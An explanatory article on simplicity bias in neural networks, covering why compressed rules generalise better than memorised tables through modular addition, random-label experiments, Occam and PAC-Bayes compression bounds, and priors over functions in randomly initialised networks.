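# Simplicity bias in neural network training, and why compressed rules generalise better than memorised tables

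## Learning a rule versus storing a table

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning procedure to prefer simpler solutions among those that fit its data. Neural networks are often large enough to store every training example, yet they usually generalise, meaning that they give correct outputs on inputs that were not in the training data. A network that had only stored its examples would be a lookup table, with an output for each training input and no rule for any other. Older statistical theory did not predict that such large networks would generalise, and simplicity bias is a leading explanation of why they do.

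A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The input, such as an image, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear operation to each sum. The most common such operation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer usually produces a probability for each possible answer.

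Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. Each step needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the current outputs match the training data. The usual choice for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change of the weights raises it fastest, and gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

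w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training repeats the step thousands or millions of times.

The training loss L depends only on the network's outputs for the training inputs. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on those inputs have the same loss, even if their outputs differ on all other inputs, so the data alone cannot determine which setting the network learns. The other factors that determine this are called the learner's inductive bias, and simplicity bias is one form of it.

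### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 can be computed with a rule or looked up in a table. The rule adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, one for each pair of numbers. Each entry is one of 113 values and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, to store, so the full table takes roughly 87,000 bits. A Python program that prints the same table needs fewer than 60 characters, or under 500 bits.

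A table can also be partly compressed. If it uses only the fact that a + b equals b + a, it needs 6,441 entries instead of 12,769, which halves its size to about 44,000 bits. Even this much compression can supply answers for unseen pairs, because the answer for (3, 5) is also the answer for (5, 3).

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested them on the other 8,939. The task is harder for a network than it looks to a person, because the network sees the numbers as abstract symbols and the input doesn't include the fact that 5 comes after 4. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who introduced this family of experiments in *Grokking*, compared the task to solving a Sudoku, since the network must fill in the blanks of an operation table whose rows and columns are labelled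 with these symbols.

A table of the 3,830 training answers contains no information about the missing ones. There are 113 to the power of 8,939 ways to complete the table, and all of them fit the training data perfectly, but only one is addition. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained fitted the training pairs early while failing on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, they learned to add the unseen pairs with nearly 100% accuracy, using a procedure based on rotations of a circle.

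### Weights, function and procedure

A network's weights, the function it computes and the procedure it uses to compute that function are different things. The function is the pairing of inputs with outputs. Looking up the answer in a complete table of 12,769 entries and following the rule "add, then subtract 113 if needed" are different procedures for computing the same function. Both give the same output for every input, so a researcher has to look inside the network to find out which one it uses.

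Networks that learn an algorithm rather than a table can still learn different algorithms for the same task. Researchers have found at least two, nicknamed "clock" and "pizza", in networks trained on modular addition, and a single network can run several in parallel, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts. Which ones appear depends partly on the training settings, according to the survey of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

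Many settings of the weights can also implement the same procedure. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias term while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. However, the gradient for the outgoing weights doubles and the gradient for the incoming weights halves, so two networks that compute the same function can develop differently under further training.

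Generalisation is a property of the function a network computes, since it depends only on the network's outputs. But training changes the weights, and when a network trains on 30% of the pairs, the procedure those weights come to implement determines its outputs for the other 70%. A stored table and an addition algorithm give the same answers on the training pairs but different answers on the rest.

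### The random-label experiment

Before 2016, researchers could reasonably argue that a model able to store its training data should not generalise. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training error and test error by the capacity of the model class, meaning the variety of labellings it can fit. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is how well the class can fit labels assigned by coin flips. If the class can fit any labels at all, the bound allows any test error, so a good fit to the training data is no evidence that the model will generalise.

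In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether successful networks have that much capacity. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" throughout training. They trained the same architectures with the same settings on the true and the random labels.

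A small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million weights, fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly. After training on true labels without weight decay (a term that shrinks the weights) or any other explicit regularisation, it classified 85.75% of test images correctly. After training on random labels, it scored 9.78%, which is about chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training set and 0.11% on the test set. The same network trained on true labels without regularisation scored 59.80% on the test set. Fitting random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor.

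The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, size and optimiser, and differed only in their data. Their capacity was therefore the same, yet their test accuracies differed by 76 percentage points. So the capacity to memorise does not prevent generalisation, and a bound that depends on capacity alone cannot explain when generalisation occurs. The classical bounds are valid but loose, as the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* points out.

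Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can store any table of outputs for n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction places each input at a separate point along a line and gives it a ReLU unit that switches on just before that point. Working along the line, one then sets each unit's outgoing weight so that the network's output at that unit's point equals the stored answer. For the 3,830 training pairs of the running example, each coded as 226 zeros and ones, 7,886 weights are enough. The network also returns a number for an unseen pair, but that number has nothing to do with addition. It depends on where the pair falls along the line and on the slopes needed to match the stored answers.

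So the networks could have stored tables, but on true labels they evidently did something better. Presumably they found something simpler, though Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a formal measure under which such enormous models are simple.

### Measures of simplicity

The literature uses "several inequivalent notions of simplicity" (*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, 2026), and five of them matter for what follows.

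The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The addition table has a Kolmogorov complexity of a few hundred bits at most. A table of the same size with random entries almost certainly has one close to 87,000 bits, because no program is much shorter than a list of the entries. The choice of programming language shifts the figure by a constant, which matters little for large objects but considerably for small ones. The serious drawback of Kolmogorov complexity is that no algorithm can compute it. A short program proves that an object's complexity is low, but there is no general way to prove that no shorter program exists.

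Experiments therefore use stand-ins, commonly Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and starts a new dictionary entry whenever it meets a stretch that it cannot copy from earlier text. The string 01010101… needs three entries at any length (a 0, a 1, and a copy of the pattern to the end), while a random string needs many. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) applied this to neural networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They took functions of seven bits, wrote each function's 128 outputs in order as one string, and compressed the string.

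Weight norm is a property of a model's weights, not of the function they compute. It is usually squared, which makes it the sum of the squares of all the weights. Suppose a linear model with two weights must output 2 for the input (1, 1). The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (11, −9) all produce this output, but their squared norms are 2, 4 and 202. Weight decay pushes training towards weights with smaller norms.

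Frequency and degree both measure how much a function wiggles. Fourier analysis splits a function into waves, and in *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured complexity as the average frequency of those waves, weighted by their strength. A function with three quarters of its strength at frequency 1 and a quarter at frequency 9 scores 3. The same measure also works with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves. Functions of bits can be built from parities, each of which depends on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. The degree of the function is the size of the largest set it needs, so a function that copies one bit has degree 1. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) treats degree as a rough approximation of Kolmogorov complexity, in which each parity is a code word whose length is the size of its set.

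Sensitivity is the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the output. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, write it as

S(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ]

with x and i drawn uniformly. The majority vote of three bits has a sensitivity of one half: flipping a bit never matters when all three agree, and matters for two of the three bits otherwise.

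These measures can disagree, sometimes completely. The table compares three functions of 20 bits.

| Function | Shortest program | Degree | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | very short | 1 | 0.05 |
| Parity of all 20 bits | very short | 20 | 1 |
| A typical random function | about a million bits | 20 | about 0.5 |

Parity is nearly as simple as copying a bit when complexity is measured by program length, but it is the most complex function possible when measured by sensitivity, more so than a random function. Sensitivity is a better guide than program length to what is hard for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that a transformer can fit highly sensitive functions only at very steep minima of the loss. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov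 complexity, but the converse can fail, as it does for parity.

Like parity, which is addition modulo 2, the running example is simple in one sense and complex in another. Changing just one of the two numbers in a sum modulo 113 always changes the answer. Teney and colleagues therefore list modular arithmetic among the complex functions, although its program fits on one line. A short program also does not guarantee that a network will learn the function. Power and colleagues found that their networks failed to learn x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the allotted training, even when given 95% of the table, and memorised those entries without finding a pattern.

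Other pairs of measures can also give conflicting results. A short program can generate the digits of π, but Lempel-Ziv compression finds no pattern in them. Weight norm depends on how the inputs are presented. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits before fitting a linear model, the norm of the smallest exact solution rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error halved.

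In practice, measures of simplicity disagree less than these cases suggest. Teney and colleagues found that frequency, polynomial order and compressed length rise and fall together across networks with random weights. So a claim that networks prefer simple functions often holds under a different measure, though a claim about one particular function may not.

### The two-part code

A measure of the model's simplicity is not enough by itself, because the simplest model of all ignores the data. The two-part code, which Jorma Rissanen made the basis of the minimum description length principle in 1978, puts simplicity and fit on one scale. To send someone a dataset D, first send a model M and then whatever corrections they need to recover the data exactly:

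total length = L(M) + L(D given M)

The best model is the one with the smallest total. The second term equals the training loss, in bits, summed over the examples, because an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event the model gives probability p.

Suppose a receiver knows the inputs of the 3,830 training pairs and needs the answers. A model that gives every answer equal probability takes almost no bits to send, but the answers then take 6.8 bits each, about 26,000 in all. A lookup table puts the same 26,000 bits in the model, and the data need no further bits. The expression `(a+b)%113` takes 72 bits, and again the data need none. If 38 of the answers (1%) are misprints, giving the position and value of each takes at most 19 bits, so the rule plus a list of exceptions takes about 800 bits, still far fewer than the table. If all the answers are random, no model is likely to improve on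 26,000 bits. The same applies to random labels for CIFAR-10, where 50,000 labels at 3.3 bits each make 166,000 bits that the network has to store.

The term L(M) is awkward when M is a neural network. The networks of Nanda and colleagues had more than 200,000 weights. At 32 bits each, those weights take up over six million bits, far more than the table the networks were supposed to improve on. A network can therefore count as a short description of the table only if most of those bits do not matter.

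*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) links small weight norms to short descriptions for transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and restrict their weights to a fixed grid of values. A description of such a network can leave out the zero weights, and most of its length is used to record the positions of the others. A small norm means few non-zero weights, so the description is short. For complex enough functions, the smallest norm (in grid units) of a network that computes the function approaches K / log₂ K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. Musat also proves that minimising the training loss plus a suitably scaled norm penalty gives a two-part code about as short as the best possible one. The proof applies to the exact minimum and does not show that gradient descent reaches it.

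## Why a compressed rule predicts unseen cases

There are few short rules, so a short rule that fits many examples is unlikely to fit them by luck. This counting argument leads to a theorem called the Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations. Anselm Blumer and three colleagues published a version of the theorem in 1987. A hypothesis here is a complete assignment of outputs to inputs. For any hypothesis, the bound limits how often it can be wrong on new inputs, given the length of its code and the number of examples it fits.

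### The Occam bound

Start with a single hypothesis, chosen before anyone has seen the data. Its true error is the probability that it gives the wrong output on a randomly drawn input. If the true error is more than ε, the hypothesis gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and gets m independent examples right with probability less than

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm)

A hypothesis that is wrong 10% of the time, for instance, has about one chance in 38,000 of getting 100 examples right.

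A learner, however, picks its hypothesis after seeing the data, from a great many candidates. With enough bad candidates, some will fit by luck. Code lengths limit this risk. Suppose that no code is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. Then Kraft's inequality holds: the sum of 2^(−L) over all hypotheses, where L is the length of each one's code in bits, is at most 1. One can therefore divide a total risk δ among all the hypotheses and give each the share δ × 2^(−L). Setting e^(−εm) equal to this share and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all m examples has

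true error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

Suppose a learner sees half of the addition table from the previous section, 6,385 pairs picked at random, and δ is 0.01. The pairs are drawn without repeats rather than independently, but that only makes a lucky fit less likely. If a rule with a 2,000-bit code fits them all, its true error is at most (1,386 + 4.6)/6,385, or about 0.22. This bound is for the whole table, including the half that the rule gets right, so the rule could still be wrong on about 44% of the unseen pairs. Guessing would be wrong on 99% of them. The expression `(a+b)%113` takes 72 bits, or 80 with an end marker, and its bound is just under 0.01.

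A table of the seen answers needs about 43,500 bits for the answers alone. The bound on its error rate is about 4.7, which excludes no possible error rate because none can exceed 1.

None of this assumes that the truth is simple. If someone gives a table of random entries the one-bit code "1" before seeing any data, and the table then matches all 6,385 pairs, its bound is 0.0008, even though no short program generates it. The same code would not justify this bound if it were assigned afterwards, since anyone can give a one-bit code to a table they have just memorised. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which applies a bound of this kind to AI research agents, likewise requires the set of possible descriptions to be fixed before the agent sees the validation data. If the truth is complicated, the theorem still holds, but no short hypothesis will fit, and the long ones that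 do fit will have useless bounds.

Real networks usually make some mistakes in training, and a second version of the bound allows for them:

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

This version is looser. For the 2,000-bit rule it gives 0.33 instead of 0.22.

### Compression bounds for image classifiers

Counting every weight at 32 bits would make the bound useless for any modern network. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") offers a way to count fewer bits. It replaces the code with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses that is fixed before training. A hypothesis with prior probability P counts as log₂(1/P) bits long. Specifying the weights less precisely also saves bits. If 1,024 equally probable settings of the weights work equally well, not specifying which one to use saves 10 bits. The guarantee then applies to a network drawn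 at random from those settings.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used compression to bound a network's error on unseen cases. They took a small network for recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), removed all but 1.5% of its weights, and rounded the rest to a few shared values, which shrank it from 168 to 8.1 kibibytes. The network also tolerated random noise in its weights, which reduced its effective size to 6.2 kibibytes. The resulting bound on the error was 46%, compared with the 90% error expected from guessing among ten digits. For ImageNet, an effective size of 350 kibibytes gave a bound of 96.5%, which is barely better than guessing but was the first bound below 100% for a realistic network on this dataset. That size is about 2.2 bits per training image, while storing each image's label would take almost 10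 bits.

Four years later, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, got much shorter codes by restricting the training itself. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of numbers. Training changes only w. A program can regenerate θ₀ and P from a random seed, so the code needs to contain little more than w, which they rounded to a few learned values. Harder tasks need a longer w, so the code length adapts to the task. Their digit network took 0.38 kilobytes.

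| Dataset | Error from guessing | Bound, Zhou and colleagues | Bound, Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | about 94% |

The bounds also reflect structure in the data, which a bound based on capacity alone cannot do. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the bound was 100% at every length of w. A short w could not fit the shuffled labels, and a w long enough to fit them took more bits than the training data. On normal images, convolutional networks, which detect local patterns, compressed better than fully connected networks with the same number of weights. Shuffling the pixels removed this advantage.

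Still, 58.2% is far above the 14% error that the Inception network in the random-label experiment achieved on the true labels. Zhang and Louis (2025), in the position paper *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, also question what makes these bounds tight. They found that most of the bound comes from the compressed network's training error, which is large, while the complexity term stays almost flat as the training set grows. A rule, unlike a table, needs no more bits when more examples arrive, so a flat code length is consistent with a learned rule. But for a given length of w, the code length can hardly vary whatever the data, so its flatness is weak evidence either way. The large training error is a more serious problem because it means the guarantee covers a worse network than the one people use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without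 any modification* (2025) finds this limitation in many bounds of this type.

Lotfi and colleagues got much tighter error bounds, 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet, by first training a network on part of the data and then coding only the later changes. They argue that these bounds explain very little, because the changes shrink to almost nothing and the bound becomes an ordinary test on held-out data, which ignores complexity. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares the two approaches on adaptors, which are small trained additions to a language model. A held-out test gives a 1,000-bit adaptor and a million-bit adaptor the same guarantee if they make equally many errors, whereas the PAC-Bayes guarantee is tighter for the shorter one. A held-out test is the easier way to find out how good a model is, but compression bounds also offer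 a reason why it works on unseen cases.

### Compression bounds for language models

The first useful bounds for language models, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), counted each training document as one example. This left relatively few examples, so the models had to be compressed so heavily that they wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead counted tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model predicts one at a time, and obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. In 2024, according to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Lotfi and others also proposed SubLoRA, which combines training in a random subspace with low-rank changes to the weights.

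All these methods compress the finished weights, so the code grows with the model even if the model has learned little. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) encode the training process instead. A student model generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, picks one so that the chosen batch is a random sample from the teacher's own distribution. The student trains on this batch and the process repeats. The code records only the teacher's picks. Anyone with the seed and the list of picks can rerun the training and recover the student exactly, without the teacher. Each pick takes few bits when the two models' distributions are already similar, so the code length depends on how much the student learned, not on how many weights it has.

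The code used around one bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for making the best use of computing power. That is around a twentieth of a bit per training token, compared with a fifth of a bit for weights rounded to four bits. The bound was tighter than the one from the previous best method, even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding did not harm the model. It was also tighter for larger models, because the length of the code grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

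Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, whereas the earlier bounds of Lotfi and colleagues had favoured smaller networks, even though larger ones generalise better in practice. Qiu and colleagues also found that when a model went through the same 100 million tokens many times, its code grew faster than its training loss fell, and the best bound came after about one pass. However, the guarantee covers only the student, which is an approximate copy of the teacher.

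### Measured simplicity as a predictor of test error

A loose bound can still rank networks correctly, so another test of the idea is to measure the simplicity of many networks and compare it with each network's generalisation gap. This gap is the difference between a network's performance on training data and on test data.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, estimated the description lengths of 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They split each training set into 40 blocks, trained on the first block, counted the bits needed to code the labels of the second using the network's predictions, trained on both, and so on. To estimate the network's description length, they took the total number of bits and subtracted the number that the final network needs to code the same labels. This estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, while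 an older estimate of the information stored in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error.

However, we should expect this measure to track the final test loss. The network predicts each block's labels before training on that block, so the total is largely a sum of test losses at smaller training sizes.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures a network's simplicity without using labels. The method gradually blends one image into another, records the network's output along the way, and fits a polynomial to that output. The polynomial is a sum of standard curves T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each with more bends than the last. To get the effective degree, the method multiplies each curve's coefficient, ignoring its sign, by the curve's number, then adds the results. For example,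 2T₁ + 0.1T₅ has an effective degree of 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5. The network's score is the average effective degree over many pairs of images.

Effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the generalisation gap when ResNet18, a standard image network, was trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of settings. Sharpness, a popular alternative that measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, correlated less well with the gap, and the norm of the weights correlated in the wrong direction. When CLIP, a model that links images and text, was fine-tuned on ImageNet with blended training images, effective degree still rose with the gap, but sharpness fell as the gap rose.

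Correlations don't show whether simplicity causes better generalisation. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore added effective degree to the training loss as a penalty. This raised the test accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.0%, and a version of the penalty that also uses the correct labels raised it to 90.8%. On ImageNet the gains were 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points, depending on the training recipe. These gains are modest, but they are more persuasive evidence than the correlations because the experimenters changed the simplicity of the function and test accuracy rose. The penalty can also reduce accuracy when the simplest feature predicts the label poorly.

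Measures based on the size of the weights have predicted generalisation less well. Zhang and Louis tested the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each route through a network and adds up the products. A tenfold change in the learning rate changed the path norm by several orders of magnitude but barely affected the test error. Code length and effective degree probably do better because they are closer to describing the function itself.

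### Fitting noise and still generalising

Neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, including any noise, and still predict well. This is called benign interpolation, and it seems to contradict the advice to trade fit against simplicity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* why classical theory has difficulty accounting for it. If 10% of all labels are wrong at random, no classifier can agree with more than 90% of new labels on average. A network with zero training error therefore has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its expected error on new data, however much data it is trained on, so no theorem can show that the gap shrinks to zero.

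The Occam bound is compatible with this. If 1% of the 6,385 answers are misprints, the addition rule plus a list of exceptions takes roughly 1,450 bits, which gives a bound of about 0.16. The list grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the bound levels off above zero. The rule makes all the predictions for unseen pairs, and the exceptions do little harm because each affects only one pair.

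In some interpolating models, the learned function is the sum of a simple part that makes the predictions and a "spiky" part that fits the noise in narrow regions around the training points. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe work by Peter Bartlett and others on such functions in linear regression and simplified two-layer networks.

Double descent is a related puzzle. In the textbook picture, test error falls as a model class grows and can capture more of the pattern, then rises as the class starts to fit noise. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that the error can fall a second time. It peaks near the size at which the class can only just fit the training data, and beyond that size it may drop below its earlier minimum. At the peak, very few functions in the class fit every point, so the learner has to use one of them, however irregular it is. A larger class contains more functions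 that fit, so the smoothest of them is at least as smooth as before. More parameters can therefore lead to a simpler function, provided that training picks out the simple ones. This explanation is consistent with the finding that larger language models need fewer bits for the same loss.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The last step of that account assumes that simpler functions are better, but David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that this cannot be true in general. Half of the addition table leaves 6,384 entries open, and there are 113 to the power of 6,384 ways to fill them. If all of these are equally likely to be correct, any answer for an unseen pair has a 1 in 113 chance of being right, so on average the addition rule does no better than a table with random guesses in the gaps.

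This theorem is compatible with the Occam bound. The seen half of the table could have contained any of about 2^43,547 sets of answers. At most 2^2,000 rules have codes of up to 2,000 bits, so fewer than one in 2^41,500 of those sets can be fitted by a rule that short. In nearly all the worlds over which Wolpert averages, the learner finds no short rule and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Finding a short rule that fits is strong evidence that the world is not one of those.

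### The objection to "Occam's razor"

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the mathematics but object to the conclusion people draw from it. They point out that classical learning theory links generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, meaning its low capacity, regardless of whether its members are simple. A small class of complicated functions therefore gets the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. Conversely, the sine curves sin(αx) have just one adjustable number, yet as a class they have infinite capacity. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the single model that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that.

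They add that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it, since any hypothesis that is short in one code is long in some other code. Calling the functions a network prefers "simple" therefore doesn't show that they are the right ones, which depends on the problem. In their view, the name "Occam's razor" makes the assumption that they are right look like an established principle.

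Compression bounds give each model its own generalisation guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such a bound is tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which depends on the problem.

Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2024) and Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), whose work Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, offer an answer. Wilson attributes benign interpolation to a flexible model class combined with a preference for functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. Lotfi and colleagues, including Goldblum and Wilson, argue that real datasets contain "a tremendous amount of structure", because otherwise nobody could learn from them. On this view, the assumption that Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise is true of real data.

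The choice of programming language can determine whether the bound is useful for a small dataset, but it matters much less for a large one, unless the language is a contrived one with an enormous translator. Suppose the addition rule is short in one language, and a program translating from that language into another takes 10,000 bits. Someone who fixed the second language in advance may have to include the translator in the code. With 6,385 examples, this adds 1.09 to the bound and makes it useless. With the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, it adds about 0.005.

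Lotfi and colleagues obtained a compression bound for CIFAR-10 without assuming that the data are compressible. They fixed a code, found a network with a short description in that code, and obtained a guarantee that holds whether or not the world is simple. They could find such a network because the data have structure, and when they destroyed that structure by shuffling the labels, the guarantee disappeared. But the bound guarantees only that error is at most 58.2%, and ordinary networks do far better. No theorem yet explains the rest of that performance. The objection that compression arguments rest on an assumption is correct for this part, because the explanation relies on the claim that networks prefer the kind of function that real data require.

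That claim also has to be checked in each domain. The shuffled pixels show that an architecture's "language" can suit natural images but be no help once their pixels are rearranged. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Damien Teney and others in which standard ReLU networks were close to optimal for image classification but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

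## The preference for simple functions before training

Researchers can test whether untrained networks favour simple functions by drawing a network's weights at random, recording which function it computes, and repeating this many times. The share of draws that produce a function f is its prior probability, P(f). If simple functions dominate the draws, the preference must come from the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from, because gradient descent has not yet been used.

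### From weights to functions

Each setting of the weights gives one function, but many settings give the same function. For a single unit with two inputs, the shares can be worked out exactly. Let each input be +1 or −1, and let the unit answer "yes" when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

The values of w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. If |b| is larger than |w₁| + |w₂|, the inputs cannot change the answer, so the function is constant. If |w₁| is larger than |w₂| + |b|, the unit copies or reverses the first input, and likewise for w₂ and the second input. If none of the three absolute values is larger than the sum of the other two, the function depends on both inputs, as "both are +1" does.

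Of the 16 possible functions of two bits, the six that are constant or depend on one input have a probability of about 11% each, and eight that depend on both inputs have about 4% each. The other two, parity and its opposite, have a probability of zero because a single unit cannot compute them.

In larger networks the shares are far more unequal. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* describes an experiment on seven-bit functions, using a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each. The network can compute almost all of the 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and ranked the functions by how often they appeared. The probability of the function at rank r was close to 1/(88.7 r). By this formula the most common function has a probability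 of about 1%, whereas an equal share would be 3 × 10^−39. All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The result was nearly the same whether the weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution, and however widely they were spread.

No sample can reach the rare functions, so the full range of probabilities, some 39 orders of magnitude, is extrapolated from the most probable functions. A similar pattern appeared when Valle-Pérez and colleagues had larger, random convolutional networks label 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. The more probable labellings had fewer images close to a boundary between classes.

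### Why the preference has to be exponential

Valle-Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the architecture but not on f. Each extra bit of complexity therefore divides the upper bound on a function's probability by 2^a.

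The bound follows from an argument about codes. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights could, in principle, calculate P(f) for every function. They could then design an efficient code in which f takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. That code word, together with a description of the architecture and the distribution, is enough to reconstruct f. If the second description takes c bits, then

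K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c

which rearranges to P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). The constant c is small, because it covers the number of layers and units but none of the weights. The constants a and b appear in the practical version because experiments replace K with a stand-in such as Lempel-Ziv complexity.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a common function must be simple, but a simple function can still be rare. The bound would hold even for a network that gave all 2^128 functions the same probability, since none of them needs much more than 128 bits to describe. Valle-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not prove that networks are biased. It predicts the form that any bias will take, and the evidence that a bias exists comes from sampling.

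A preference for individual simple functions also does not guarantee that a random network will be simple, because complex functions are so much more numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), their combined probability is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

If a is 0.8, any particular 20-bit function is 2^64 times as likely as any particular 100-bit function. But there are 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions, so a random network is 2^16, or about 65,000, times as likely to compute some 100-bit function as some 20-bit one. If a is 1, the two exponentials cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely.

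In that case a modest amount of data is enough to pick out a simple rule. Suppose the correct seven-bit function takes 30 bits to describe and the learner sees 64 of the 128 answers. With about 128 equally likely levels of complexity, the function's prior probability is 2^−30 divided by 128, or 2^−37. A function that is right only half the time has a 2^−64 chance of fitting 64 random examples, so all such functions together keep a probability of at most about 2^−64. The correct function is therefore more probable than all of them combined by a factor of 2^27, or over a hundred million. Functions that are nearly right can still have substantial probability, so some errors are likely. If all functions had equal prior probability, the correct one would be just one of 2^64 equally likely functions that fit the data.

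### Weakening the preference on purpose

Early experiments showed that ReLU networks preferred simple functions and generalised well, but nobody could vary that preference to test whether it was responsible. Changing the scale of a ReLU network's random weights barely alters its prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped activation function. A tanh unit with small weights stays on the nearly straight middle of the curve, but large weights make it behave more like a switch, and small differences between inputs can then grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

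Their network had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. They drew its weights from normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. At a standard deviation of 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network, and all levels of complexity were nearly equally likely, as they are when a equals 1.

At scale 8, the prior still favoured individual simple functions, giving each of the simplest about 10^25 times the average probability. But the average is 3 × 10^−39, so each had a probability of only about 3 × 10^−14, and random networks at this scale nearly always computed complex functions.

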